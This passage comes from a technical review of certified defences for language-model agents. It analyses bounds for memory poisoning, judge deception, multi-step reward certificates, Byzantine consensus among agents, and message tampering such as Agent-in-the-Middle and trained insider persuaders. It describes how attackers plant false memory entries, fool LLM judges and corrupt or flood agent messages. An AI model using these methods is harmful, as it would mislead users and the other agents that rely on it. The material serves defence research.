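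The defence also counts as successful when the agent answers "I don't know", so an unsuccessful attack does not mean that the agent gave the right answer. Sharma reports accuracy only for questions without an attack, where it fell from 90 to 85 per cent. If the 80 such trials were divided evenly among the four configurations, the drop is one answer out of 20, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the defence reduces accuracy.

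Accuracy could fall sharply when only one entry contains the true answer. Like a single false entry, it appears in a quarter of the subsets, so it has a 10.4 per cent chance of appearing in at least three of five runs. For the answer to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing that often, five of the 20 entries would have to contain it. The questions in Sharma's accuracy test could presumably be answered from several entries or from the model's general knowledge.

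### Comparison with A-MemGuard

In Sharma's comparison, a simplified version of A-MemGuard, an uncertified defence, did better than SMSR against a single false entry. It answers once from memory and once from the model's own knowledge, and uses the second answer if the two disagree. The attack succeeded against it in 3.8 per cent of 450 trials, compared with 8.0 per cent for SMSR. If the trials are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, although Sharma calls the two defences comparable because their confidence intervals overlap.

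A model cannot verify an imaginary company's policies, so the simplified defence would often discard true entries along with false ones. The low figure may therefore come with much lower accuracy on questions without an attack, which Sharma does not report.

The original method, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is more elaborate. It derives a separate line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, rejects those that deviate from the rest, and stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson for later decisions. Against a query-only attack like that of Dong and colleagues, it reduced the average attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7 to 25.6 per cent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough consistent forgeries to become the consensus. SMSR also fails in that case, but its bound indicates in advance how many forged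 entries are needed.

### The most frequent label need not have a majority

According to the proof of SMSR's bound, the attacker needs more than half of the runs to win. But the algorithm returns the most frequent of three labels, which doesn't have to be a majority. With seven runs, for example, three "malicious" labels beat two "correct" and two "neither".

With one false entry in a pool of 20 and seven runs, Sharma gives a bound of 0.071, the chance that at least four runs are contaminated. But three can be enough, and the chance of at least three is 0.244. Under the algorithm as written, lowering the bound to 0.10 would require a pool of 30 entries, not the 18 that Sharma calculates.

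The higher figure is a worst case, but attack success can exceed 0.071 under ordinary conditions. Suppose each clean run is equally likely to be "correct" or "neither", because the random subset may not contain the relevant policy. Four clean runs then split two and two with probability 3/8. The attacker wins outright 13.5 per cent of the time, nearly twice the stated limit.

With five runs, two "malicious" labels can at best tie the vote, which happens when the other three labels are two "correct" and one "neither". The algorithm does not specify how to break ties. If the attacker won every tie, the bound for one false entry would rise from 0.104 to 0.367. Such ties might explain why the measured rates for paraphrases were above the stated bound in all three settings, but so might chance, since each excess was less than two percentage points.

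Requiring an absolute majority repairs the proof. The agent returns an answer only if its label has at least three votes out of five, or four out of seven, and otherwise abstains. The bounds of 0.104 and 0.071 are then correct, provided the judge labels answers correctly. However, in the example with evenly mixed clean runs, one false entry would make an agent using seven runs abstain on 44 per cent of questions. The agent can avoid abstaining by counting "correct" and "neither" as one label for the vote, because one of two labels always has a majority when the number of runs is odd.

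### Separate groups would give a stronger guarantee

Once the rule requires an absolute majority, separate groups work better than random subsets for a pool of this size. The agent could divide the 20 entries into four separate groups of five, as RobustRAG does with documents, and answer once from each. Two false entries can contaminate at most two groups, and a majority takes three, so the attacker's answer cannot win with one or two false entries. SMSR's bounds for those cases are 10.4 and 40.2 per cent respectively. The separate groups also need only four runs instead of five.

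An attacker with three false entries wins if they fall into three different groups. If the agent assigns entries to groups at random, this happens with probability (15/19) × (10/18), or 43.9 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for five random subsets. The small memory would benefit even more. If its 11 entries are divided into three groups, an attacker with one false entry cannot win, whereas SMSR's bound is 41.5 per cent.

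Sharma rejects separate groups because a persistent attacker can plant an entry in each of them. But an attacker with that many entries also defeats the random subsets, usually more easily.

### Deceiving the judge

Applying the label "malicious" also requires knowing which claim is false. In the experiments, each scenario came with the true and the false answer, but in Sharma's algorithm the judge receives only the question and the agent's answer. If the judge cannot recognise a false policy from these, it may label the policy "correct". If it can, the agent could discard the answer without a vote.

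One such error can defeat the vote. Suppose all the clean runs give the right answer, but the judge labels both true and false answers "correct". That label wins unanimously, and the agent returns the first answer with that label, which comes from the first run. That run's subset contains the false entry 25 per cent of the time, the same as if the agent had answered once from a random subset.

The experiments cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the judge's labels also determined whether an attack had succeeded. A false answer that the judge labelled "correct" would have counted as a success for the defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the judge on 82 of 84 answers, which suggests the judge is reliable on ordinary answers, but none of those answers had been written to deceive a judge.

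LLM judges are known to be easy to deceive. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found them vulnerable both when scoring single answers and when comparing two. According to the review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), those tests covered 15 attack methods and 12 models, and changing the prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. One attack on a commercial judge combined optimised text with a long irrelevant ending and raised average scores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

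An attacker can influence SMSR's judge through a memory entry that tells the agent to include certain text in its answer. If the judge reads each answer separately, that text affects only contaminated runs. If it reads all five together to save calls, one contaminated answer can change the labels of the clean ones, and the bound no longer holds. Sharma suggests changing the judge model and its instructions from time to time, which makes an attack harder to prepare but provides no formal guarantee.

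A safer design checks only which answers make the same claim, not which are true. Requiring an absolute majority then matters even more, because clean answers can fall into more than two groups. Under a plurality vote with seven runs, two matching false answers could beat five clean answers that all differ, and the chance of at least two contaminated runs is 56 per cent. With an absolute majority, the bound stays at 7.1 per cent.

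Many of Sharma's scenarios do not need a judge. For example, if the question is how long the company keeps personal data, the agent can have each run return a number of months, and a program can count how many runs returned each number.

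## From one decision to many steps and many agents

Agents usually make more than one decision. The payments agent may settle 50 refund requests in a day, and a robot may choose an action several times a second. Errors can accumulate, because a bad decision may leave the agent in a worse position for the next one. In a team, an agent's decisions also affect the messages it sends, so an attack on one agent can reach the others.

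### A guarantee for total reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each step and tries to maximise the total. Sun and colleagues prove one reward certificate for voting and another for the median. Both certificates compare AME's reward under attack with that of an unattacked base agent, which acts at each step on a single random subset of its messages.

The certificate for voting requires the winning action to have enough votes at every step to be certified as benign. AME's total reward under attack is then at least as high as the base agent's in its worst possible run. This holds because every action AME takes is benign, so the base agent could have drawn a subset that leads to the same action at each step and collected the same reward.

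This guarantee is weak because the worst possible run can be extremely unlikely. Suppose the payments agent handles 50 requests, and for each request only one of the 36 honest pairs leads to refusal. An attacker with two corrupted reports can then force 50 certified refusals if the other honest votes are divided as in the earlier example. The base agent would refuse all 50 requests with a probability of only about 1 in 10⁷⁸.

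Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the worst reward by running the base agent during training. This estimate is too optimistic, because the worst run in any sample is at least as good as the worst possible run. The guarantee is much stronger when the honest pairs agree, because the base agent's runs then differ only because of randomness in its environment.

One uncertified step is enough to break the guarantee, because it may put the agent in a situation that the base agent would never have reached. The agent's own records must also be free of old messages. If the payments agent keeps Monday's reports in its context, a false report can influence every pair on Tuesday, including the clean ones.

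### How much reward a median can lose

A median can be a number that no honest subset proposed, so the base agent might never have taken that action. The certificate for numerical actions therefore limits how much the difference can matter. It uses four quantities:

- ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the range of the clean proposals.
- ε_P is the largest difference between the probabilities of the next states after two such actions, added up over all states. It lies between 0 and 2.
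- γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait.
- V_max is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward.

If clean subsets are in the majority, the expected total under attack falls below the base agent's by at most

(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P)/(1 − γ)

Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The total discounted reward is then at most V_max = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. With ε_R = 0.1 and ε_P = 0.05, the attack at a single step can reduce immediate reward by up to 0.1 and later reward by up to 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45. Over all steps, these losses add up to at most 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 after discounting. An agent that would have earned 10 without the attack is therefore guaranteed only 4.5.

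The bound is tighter when rewards are never negative. An ε_P of 0.05 means that 2.5 per cent of the probability moves from some next states to others, which reduces later reward by at most 10 per unit of probability moved. The later loss per step is then 0.9 × 0.025 × 10 = 0.225 instead of 0.45, and the bound on total loss falls to 3.25.

Longer horizons weaken the guarantee quickly. With γ = 0.99, V_max rises to 100 and the original formula gives a loss bound of 505, which is more than the largest possible loss.

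A more basic problem is that ε_P compares the probabilities of next states and ignores the distance between those states. Suppose a vehicle moves without any randomness, and two accelerations put it at 10.00 and 10.01 metres. Because these states differ, ε_P has its maximum value of 2, and the permitted loss in the example with γ = 0.9 is 181 out of a possible 10. Sun and colleagues describe the certificate as useful when the environment is relatively smooth, but with this measure the environment must also be noisy. If the vehicle's position follows a normal distribution, ε_P = 0.05 allows the mean positions under two actions to differ by only about 6 per cent of the standard deviation. A bound based on distances between states would suit most machines better.

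### Small failure probabilities over 50 steps

When the agent uses every subset and its model is deterministic, the certificates involve no probability, so 50 certified decisions are as safe as one. With sampling, if each certificate fails with probability at most δ, all 50 hold with probability at least 1 − 50δ. If the agent draws a fresh sample for each decision, this bound improves slightly to (1 − δ)^50. When δ is 0.1 per cent, both bounds give a probability of about 95 per cent that all 50 of the day's certificates hold.

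The table applies this to the payments agent's median over pairs, with two of nine reports corrupted.

| Pairs drawn per decision | Median certain to lie between clean proposals, one decision | All 50 decisions, with a fresh draw each time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 97.2% | 24% |
| 31 | 100% | 100% |

A small risk of error in each decision adds up over many decisions. A voting rule that requires eight of ten sampled pairs issues a false certificate at most 0.57 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one false certificate in 50 decisions can be as high as 25 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the risk in each decision must be no more than 0.02 per cent.

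If the same two colleagues stay corrupted all day, the agent can draw its pairs once and keep them instead of redrawing them for each decision. Every decision then has the same number of contaminated pairs. With 30 pairs, this raises the probability that all 50 medians are protected from 24 to 97.2 per cent. It works only if the attacker chooses whom to corrupt without knowing the draw, and an attacker who watches the agent for long enough may work out which pairs it drew.

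### Certificates for whole conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies the same accumulation in conversations between one language model and a user who wants harmful content. The user may change a few characters in each message. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that all replies in k turns are safe.

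If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, then all k turns are safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is about 60 per cent for ten turns and 8 per cent for 50. No better bound is possible for a system in which each turn is safe with probability exactly p, regardless of the earlier turns.

To improve on p^k for other systems, Liu and colleagues divide conversations into modes, which are groups of similar states, and set separate safety bounds for staying in a mode and for moving between modes. In their example, staying is safe with probability at least 0.98, and moving is safe with probability at least 0.7. If a conversation of 20 turns contains three moves, the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or 0.243, compared with 0.122 from p^k with p = 0.9. The gain depends on moves being rare, and the user has some control over how often they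 happen. If the user can force a move at every turn, the bound falls to 0.7^20, or 0.0008.

They also measure how far a conversation is from the nearest unsafe state. A system has safety persistence if, with probability at least β, the next state is safe and keeps a fixed share of this distance. This gives a bound of β^k, which they present as an improvement when β exceeds p, but β cannot exceed p under their own definitions. Every state that meets the condition for β is also safe, so the worst-case probability of meeting that condition is at most the worst-case probability of being safe. They report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. β can be higher here only because it was estimated from sampled messages, which may not include the worst ones.

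The formula that combines the two ideas has a similar problem. It equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for every move, so it can never exceed that bound. Yet the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound over five turns and 0.34 for modes alone.

In the experiments, the user could change up to five characters per message. The reported lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for five turns ranged from 0.28 for Vicuna-7B to 0.55 for GPT-4o, and for ten turns from 0.08 to 0.32. The plain p^k bounds for five turns, which don't depend on the doubtful steps, were 0.22 and 0.44. All six models are old by current standards. They stayed safe more often than the bounds require, including in 46 to 78 per cent of five-turn conversations that followed a script of increasingly harmful requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those requests exceed the certificate's limit on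 character changes, so the result does not confirm the guarantee. A rewritten report from another agent would also exceed that limit.

### How the number of corrupted messages can grow

Sun and colleagues' reward certificates assume that the other agents follow fixed policies. The certificates cover an attacker who corrupts messages to one agent and does not attack the others. In both of the paper's main tasks, an agent's actions do not affect the others, and its messages describe what it has observed. For example, a distributor that has ordered the wrong stock still reports its customers' true demand.

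Language-model agents often exchange conclusions instead. Suppose two agents in the team of ten are captured, and all ten exchange recommendations for several rounds. In the first round, each honest agent receives at most two corrupted messages. If these lead one honest agent to recommend refusal, the other honest agents receive three misleading messages in the next round, which is more than a method based on pairs can tolerate.

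The number cannot grow if every honest agent's outgoing message is certified unchanged. The proof is by induction:

1. In the first round, the honest agents write from their own evidence, so their messages are the same as they would be without the attack.
2. Suppose this is true in some round. Each honest agent then receives at most two messages that differ from those in the run without an attack.
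3. The unchanged-action certificate covers any two altered messages. Each honest agent therefore sends the same message in the next round as it would have sent without the attack.

Step 3 can be repeated for any number of rounds, but the certificate must cover everything in the message. If an agent sends a freely written explanation with its certified recommendation, the attack may have changed the explanation. Agents should therefore exchange only the fields they vote on. Each agent's model must also be deterministic.

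The condition is hard to meet because every honest agent has to meet it in every round. With two corrupted messages out of nine, an agent that reads messages one at a time needs an original vote of at least 7 to 2. If one honest agent fails to meet the condition and sends an altered message, the other agents receive three altered messages and need a vote of at least 8 to 1. If a second honest agent fails, the rest need a unanimous vote.

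### Why benign actions are not enough

A benign-action certificate does not stop the growth. Suppose that, without an attack, six of the ten agents would first recommend payment and four would pass the case to a human. Each agent then reads the other nine agents' messages one at a time and adopts the majority view. Every agent sees a majority for payment, so all ten recommend it in the second round.

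Now suppose the attacker controls two of the six and makes them recommend a human. Each honest agent sees at least five votes for a human and at most four for payment, so all eight recommend a human in the second round. This action is benign, and its five or six votes are more than the three needed to certify it. But all ten messages differ from those in the run without an attack.

Further rounds can move the outcome further from what it would have been without the attack. If eight honest agents have requested human review of a case, a language model may treat it as suspicious and refuse the refund. Refusal then counts as benign in the third round, because the uncorrupted messages of the second round lead to it. Each certificate is correct for its own round, but the later ones start from messages the attack has already influenced.

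A weaker property can carry over from round to round. Suppose the agents exchange numbers, and each honest agent's model always proposes a number between the smallest and largest it has read. The median then stays between clean proposals, which lie within the range of the honest messages. By the same induction, the honest agents' numbers never leave their starting range. A developer could try to establish a similar property for actions by checking that the model never refuses when given honest reports that recommend only payment or referral.

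Agents can also avoid the problem by forwarding original evidence, such as the delivery record, instead of conclusions drawn from one another's messages. A misled agent then won't mislead others, as long as it copies the evidence faithfully.

### How far one bad agent's influence spreads

Honest agents pass errors on in experiments, though how often depends heavily on the model. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on questions that all honest agents had answered correctly at first.

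With three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B and difficult mathematics problems, this happened for 13.6 per cent of the questions. When the third agent was an adversary arguing for a wrong answer, it happened for 30.8 per cent, even though only two honest agents could change their answers. With GPT-4.1 on the same kind of problems, the adversary raised the rate only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent.

Model diversity seemed to help. When Nilayam and colleagues kept the adversary but replaced one honest Llama agent with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent, the rate fell from 30.8 to 6.1 per cent. The new agent may also have been better at mathematics, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from diversity.

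Bad agents can do some of the damage to a team directly through their own actions, without any spread to other agents. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a game in which a joint hunt succeeds only if at least three take part. The simulator reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the hunt itself. The hunt succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time with one agent reversed and 12.3 per cent with four reversed. If the agents' original choices had counted, the hunt would still have succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time with four reversed. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves, and a smaller part came from agents who lost confidence after reading the false record.

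### Reaching agreement despite Byzantine agents

Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied Byzantine agreement, which requires all honest members of a group to end up with the same value. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) summarises the classical conditions for a fully connected network. Agreement among N agents, B of them Byzantine, is possible if and only if N is at least 3B + 1, and it takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages. A team of ten can therefore tolerate up to three Byzantine agents, and with three it needs at least four rounds.

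The limit is a third rather than a half because a Byzantine agent can send different messages to different agents. Suppose agent A in a team of three tells B to pay, and C tells B that A said to refuse. Either A gave B and C different instructions or C misreported A's instruction, and B cannot tell which.

Agents can agree on an incorrect value. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume every non-Byzantine participant executes each protocol step correctly. An LLM agent can follow every rule for exchanging messages and still approve an invalid step because it reasoned incorrectly.

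The classical results show that a suitable algorithm exists, but a group of prompted models does not necessarily behave like one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of four to 16 agents to settle on one of their starting numbers. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 75.4 per cent when the prompt did not mention Byzantine agents and 59.1 per cent when it warned that there might be some.

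When Berdoz and colleagues added Byzantine agents, most failed runs ran out of time, and the group rarely stopped on an invalid result. The stopping rule contributed to this, because agents could end a run only if two thirds of them voted to stop. With eight honest and four Byzantine agents, one hesitant honest agent could keep the run going.

### Removing extreme numbers

Anand and Pappas tried to help such groups with a classical filter. Before an agent's model receives the numbers proposed in the last round, a program removes the B lowest and the B highest. At most B numbers come from Byzantine agents, so this removes any that lie above or below all the honest ones. The remaining numbers lie within the honest range, as AME's median does.

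The experiments used 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and varying numbers of Byzantine agents. The agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. With the filter, they agreed in nearly all of the 30 trials for each setting. In a smaller test with four Byzantine agents and ten trials per setting, agreement rose from 50 to 100 per cent when the randomness of the model's output was low, and from 0 to 90 per cent when it was higher.

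The classical proof does not cover these agents, because it requires each agent to calculate its next number by a fixed averaging rule, and here a language model chooses the number. The Byzantine agents pushed towards the two ends of the scale, where the filter is designed to remove numbers. This may be why the filter kept working with more Byzantine agents than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposes numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter.

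Part of the filter's benefit was unrelated to Byzantine agents. When all 15 agents were honest but the filter still removed six numbers from each end, agreement rose from 60 to 100 per cent. The agents saw only the few numbers in the middle, which probably made it easier to converge.

### Letting each agent score its neighbours

Text answers have no natural order, so a program cannot simply remove the highest and lowest. Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the filter proposed by Lee and colleagues, orders them by scores instead. Each agent first answers the question and rates its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round it then does the following:

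1. It receives its neighbours' answers and rates each of them itself, so a Byzantine agent gains nothing by claiming to be confident.
2. Of the answers it rates below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It reads the remaining answers and their scores, and revises its own answer.

Lee and colleagues call agents outside the Byzantine group reliable. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that the method allows each reliable agent to have.

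The network must be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. In a team of seven agents that can all talk to one another, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, so each of its members has at least four neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 4-robust and allows F = 3. A fully connected team of ten is 5-robust and allows F = 4.

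A reliable agent provably keeps no answer that it rates below all the reliable agents' answers, but its filter can still discard other reliable agents' answers and keep false ones. Suppose a reliable agent in the group of seven rates its own answer at 0.8, its three reliable neighbours' answers at 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, and three persuasive falsehoods at 0.85, 0.9 and 0.9. With F = 3, it discards all three neighbours' answers and keeps the falsehoods. The guarantee still holds, because every answer it keeps scores above 0.6, the lowest score it gave to a reliable agent's answer.

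Lee and colleagues also prove that after each agent ignores up to F neighbours, some agent can still reach all others through a chain of messages. They conclude that the reliable agents remain connected to one another, but this does not follow, because the agent that reaches everyone may be Byzantine. If all four reliable agents rate the answers as in the example, none of them accepts messages from another reliable agent.

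A (2F + 1)-robust network would prevent this. For any two separate groups of reliable agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. At most F of these neighbours are Byzantine and the agent ignores at most F more, so it listens to at least one reliable agent outside its group. Under this condition, a fully connected team of seven can have at most one Byzantine agent, and a team of ten at most two.

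### How SAC performed

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, which relies on the confidence senders report. Most of their teams had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in fully connected networks. The last row gives the results with three adversaries and no weaker agents.

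| Strong model and task | SAC, before and after | CP-WBFT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| GPT-5, commonsense questions | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition mathematics | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

SAC clearly contained the adversaries better than CP-WBFT, but the attack was much harder on CP-WBFT because the adversaries relied on false confidence, which SAC ignores. Their answers were replayed from a weak model, not arguments written to win a high score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that testing only this type of attack is a limitation.

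The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the strongest, each solved every problem alone but lost seven points by talking to the adversaries. Discussion helped most where the agents had more to learn from one another. In the third row of the table, the weaker agents' accuracy also rose, from 42 to 55 per cent.

SAC needs few model calls because an agent can rate all its neighbours' answers in a single call. Seven agents make 91 calls in six rounds. Ten agents would make 130 in six rounds, compared with 2,160 if every agent used AME with pairs in each round.

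### A trained insider

*Persuasion from Within*, from November 2026, tested these defences against a more capable opponent. Three honest agents and one insider debated multiple-choice questions or tried to agree on a number. The insider was a small language model trained to mislead the group. It could influence the other agents only through its messages and stated answers.

In the debates, the insider reduced the honest agents' accuracy from about 69 to 25 per cent. The three defences each recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy under attack to 46 per cent with a filter from the same family as Anand and Pappas's, 37 per cent with SAC and 32 per cent with CP-WBFT. A separate model that read the debates to find the insider identified it in only 13 per cent of them.

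The results were worse in the number game. The honest agents agreed in 46 per cent of games without an insider and 14 per cent with one. When there was an insider, trimming raised agreement to 23 per cent, but SAC and CP-WBFT did not improve it. When there was no insider, SAC lowered agreement to 25 per cent. This is probably because no number in the game is more correct than another, so the agents have nothing sensible to rate.

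The team met the condition that Lee and colleagues set for SAC, since it had one Byzantine agent and four fully connected agents form a 2-robust network. It did not meet the stricter condition, which requires a (2F + 1)-robust network, or 3-robust in this case. Another weakness of the debates is that an agent reads together all the messages that pass the filter, so one persuasive message can change how it understands the rest.

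AME would confine such a message to the contaminated subsets, but the study did not test AME, and a team of four provides few messages to vote on. Each honest agent receives three messages, one of them corrupted. If the agent reads them one at a time, two matching votes certify a benign action. Stopping the attack from spreading requires an unchanged action, which can be certified only if all three original votes agree.

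The most effective defence was additional training. The researchers recorded debates with an earlier version of the insider and trained the honest agents to prefer the answers they had given without an attack. Accuracy was then 71 per cent without the insider and 69 per cent with it. The trained agents also reached 68 per cent accuracy against a persuasive model from earlier work, compared with 43 per cent for untrained agents. This defence is not certified, and nobody retrained the insider against the improved agents, so a retrained insider might still find arguments that work on them.

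## How many messages an attacker can corrupt

A certificate protects the payments agent against up to C corrupted messages, but no proof can establish how many messages an attacker will corrupt. That number depends on who can join the team, how messages travel and what the agents have in common.

An agent that votes over every subset can work out the largest C for which its decision is certified, so it does not have to fix C in advance. With nine reports read in pairs, for example, 22 votes certify a benign action against three corrupted reports, and 16 votes certify it against two. The agent could require 22 votes for large refunds and fewer for small ones, but someone still has to judge whether protection against three corrupted reports is enough.

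### What makes C grow

Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers by their position. An attacker may control content outside the team, act as an ordinary user, control one or more members, or control shared infrastructure such as a message router. The position largely determines how many of the nine reports the attacker can corrupt:

| What the attacker controls | Corrupted reports |
|---|---|
| One colleague | 1 of 9 |
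| One link to the payments agent | 1 of 9 |
| A server that relays all messages | 9 of 9 |
| A web page on which four colleagues rely | 4 of 9 |
| A flaw in a model that five colleagues use | 5 of 9 |
| Accounts for s new agents | s of 9 + s |

Hijacked agents add to C one at a time if the attacker needs separate effort to capture each one. That is no longer true when several agents share a password or tool. A hijacked agent may also mislead others in later rounds.

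Each tampered link also adds one corrupted message, unless the messages pass through a common server. If every colleague signs its reports, a hijacked server can no longer rewrite them, and the count in the third row falls from nine to zero. The server can still withhold reports, and it can resend old ones unless each signed report includes the case number.

An attacker may be able to flood a system with fake agents at almost no effort, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. Suppose the payments agent accepts reports from anyone and receives nine honest ones. If it takes the median over pairs of reports, it can tolerate three fakes, because 36 of the 66 pairs then contain no fake report. With four fakes, only 36 of 78 pairs are clean, which is less than half. Assuming that at most a fifth of the agents are malicious does not help, because the attacker can raise that fraction at will.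 Yang and colleagues call such claims incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member, including any agents that other agents create during a run. The payments agent could accept reports only from nine named senders and treat whatever a sender's helpers write as part of that sender's single report. A captured sender could then create a thousand helpers and still corrupt only one report.

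If all nine colleagues run on the same model, a flaw in it can raise C from zero to nine at once. If three models each power three colleagues, a flaw in one model corrupts three reports, which is too many when reports are read in pairs but not when they are read one at a time. To limit a single flaw to two corrupted reports, the team needs at least five models, each powering no more than two colleagues. Even then, more than two reports could be corrupted at once if the models have similar training data or read the same poisoned page.

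Such common causes limit what a larger C can achieve. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of capturing each of the nine colleagues. The chance of three or more captures, which is more than reading reports in pairs can tolerate, is about 0.8 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw corrupts all nine reports raises the total risk to 1.8 per cent. Reading reports one at a time tolerates four corrupted reports and nearly eliminates the risk from separate captures, but the total falls only to 1.0 per cent. To reduce it further, the developer has to make the colleagues less alike.

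### Two studies of message tampering

Sun and colleagues also justify a small C by arguing that an attacker who changed most of the messages would probably be detected. Two studies of language-model teams are relevant to this argument, although their teams are smaller than the payments agent's.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts all messages to one victim agent and uses a language model to write instructions for the victim, adapting them after each exchange. The attacker cannot tamper with the other agents or the links between them. Because the attacker can corrupt every message the victim receives (C = n), no certificate based on counting messages can help the victim. The victim then acts towards the other agents like a hijacked agent.

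The teams had three to six agents, usually running on GPT-4o. In a fully connected team of three, each of the victim's colleagues receives two messages, one of them from the victim. AME requires fewer than half of the messages an agent receives to be corrupted, so it could not give the colleagues a certificate either.

In the main tests, the attacker made the team produce a prescribed change, such as a wrong answer label or an extra function in a program, in 40.7 to 98.5 per cent of cases, and made it refuse to work in 63.8 to 99.3 per cent. Success depended heavily on the victim's position. On biology questions in a fully connected team, the answer-label attack succeeded in 43.9 per cent of cases when the victim spoke second and 95.3 per cent when it spoke third and last.

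He et al. also attacked two systems in which agents with different roles write software together. In MetaGPT, the attacks' success rates ranged from 75.7 to 100 per cent. In ChatDev, they were between 45 and 70 per cent when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, and zero when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer. He et al. attribute the zeros to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and output of each phase. Limiting what an agent's output can affect may therefore help even when the attacker controls every message the agent receives.

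In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tamper with messages over several rounds while keeping them close to the originals. The attacker controls "part of" the communication links, but the study does not specify how many. It targets at most one participant per round and may skip rounds. Most teams again had three agents.

The attacker's goal appeared in the final output in 71.8 to 95.3 per cent of cases. The attacking model chose its own goal for each task, which probably made success easier than a prescribed goal would have. When a monitoring model inspected the messages, the attack scored 67.5 to 82.6 per cent for stealth, compared with 12.1 to 48.5 per cent for Agent-in-the-Middle in the same tests. An attacker can therefore do serious damage without being obvious, which weakens the argument from detection.

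One example also shows why the limit of one target per round can be misleading. The attacker altered one participant's message in the first round and another's in the second, then stopped. By the fourth round, two of the three participants gave the wrong answer. If an agent keeps earlier rounds in its prompt, the count of corrupted messages must include all those corrupted so far, not just those in the current round.

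Both attacks alter messages in transit. Yan and colleagues recommend signing messages, which would stop such changes unless the attacker also had the sender's key. The two studies therefore measure the damage when messages are unprotected, and do not show how many agents an attacker could compromise in a team that signs its messages.

### When honest messages share a mistake

Agents can also make the same mistake without an attack. If a developer counts the resulting wrong reports towards C, one shared mistake can produce more of them than any limit allows. If the developer leaves them out, the certificate still holds, but the action it certifies may be wrong.

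Suppose that each of m uncorrupted messages supports the right action with probability p, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The share of these messages that support the right action then has variance

p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent messages (ρ = 0), the variance falls towards zero as the team grows, so the share of corrupted messages in a large team is almost always close to p. If the messages are correlated, the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p), and m messages give the same variance as only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, seven messages are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, 26 to 3.1, and no number of messages to more than 3.3.

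In a simple model of the effect on a vote, all uncorrupted messages follow one shared judgement in 30 per cent of cases, and that judgement is right with probability 0.9. In the other cases, each uncorrupted message is independently right with probability 0.9. The correlation between any two uncorrupted messages is therefore 0.3. The agent reads the messages one at a time, and all wrong and corrupted messages support the same action.

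| Messages received | Corrupted | Wrong action wins, independent errors | Wrong action wins, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 29 | 3 | less than 0.001% | 3.0% |

The remaining 3 per cent comes from cases in which every uncorrupted message is wrong. The vote is then unanimous or nearly unanimous, so the wrong action is certified with more votes than it needs. Adding more agents of the same kind does not help.

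Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, trace such errors to what language models have in common, including their training data and prompts. They examined cases in which most agents were wrong but at least one was right, so a majority vote fails by definition. Their method arranges the agents' reasoning in a tree, and another model compares the arguments at each point where they diverge. It found the right answer in 65 per cent of such cases on school mathematics and 82 per cent on competition problems. Over all cases, including those where the majority was right, accuracy rose by about 3 points on average. However, the comparison puts competing arguments into one prompt, so it would lose AME's separation of clean from contaminated decisions.

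### Removing suspected messages before the vote

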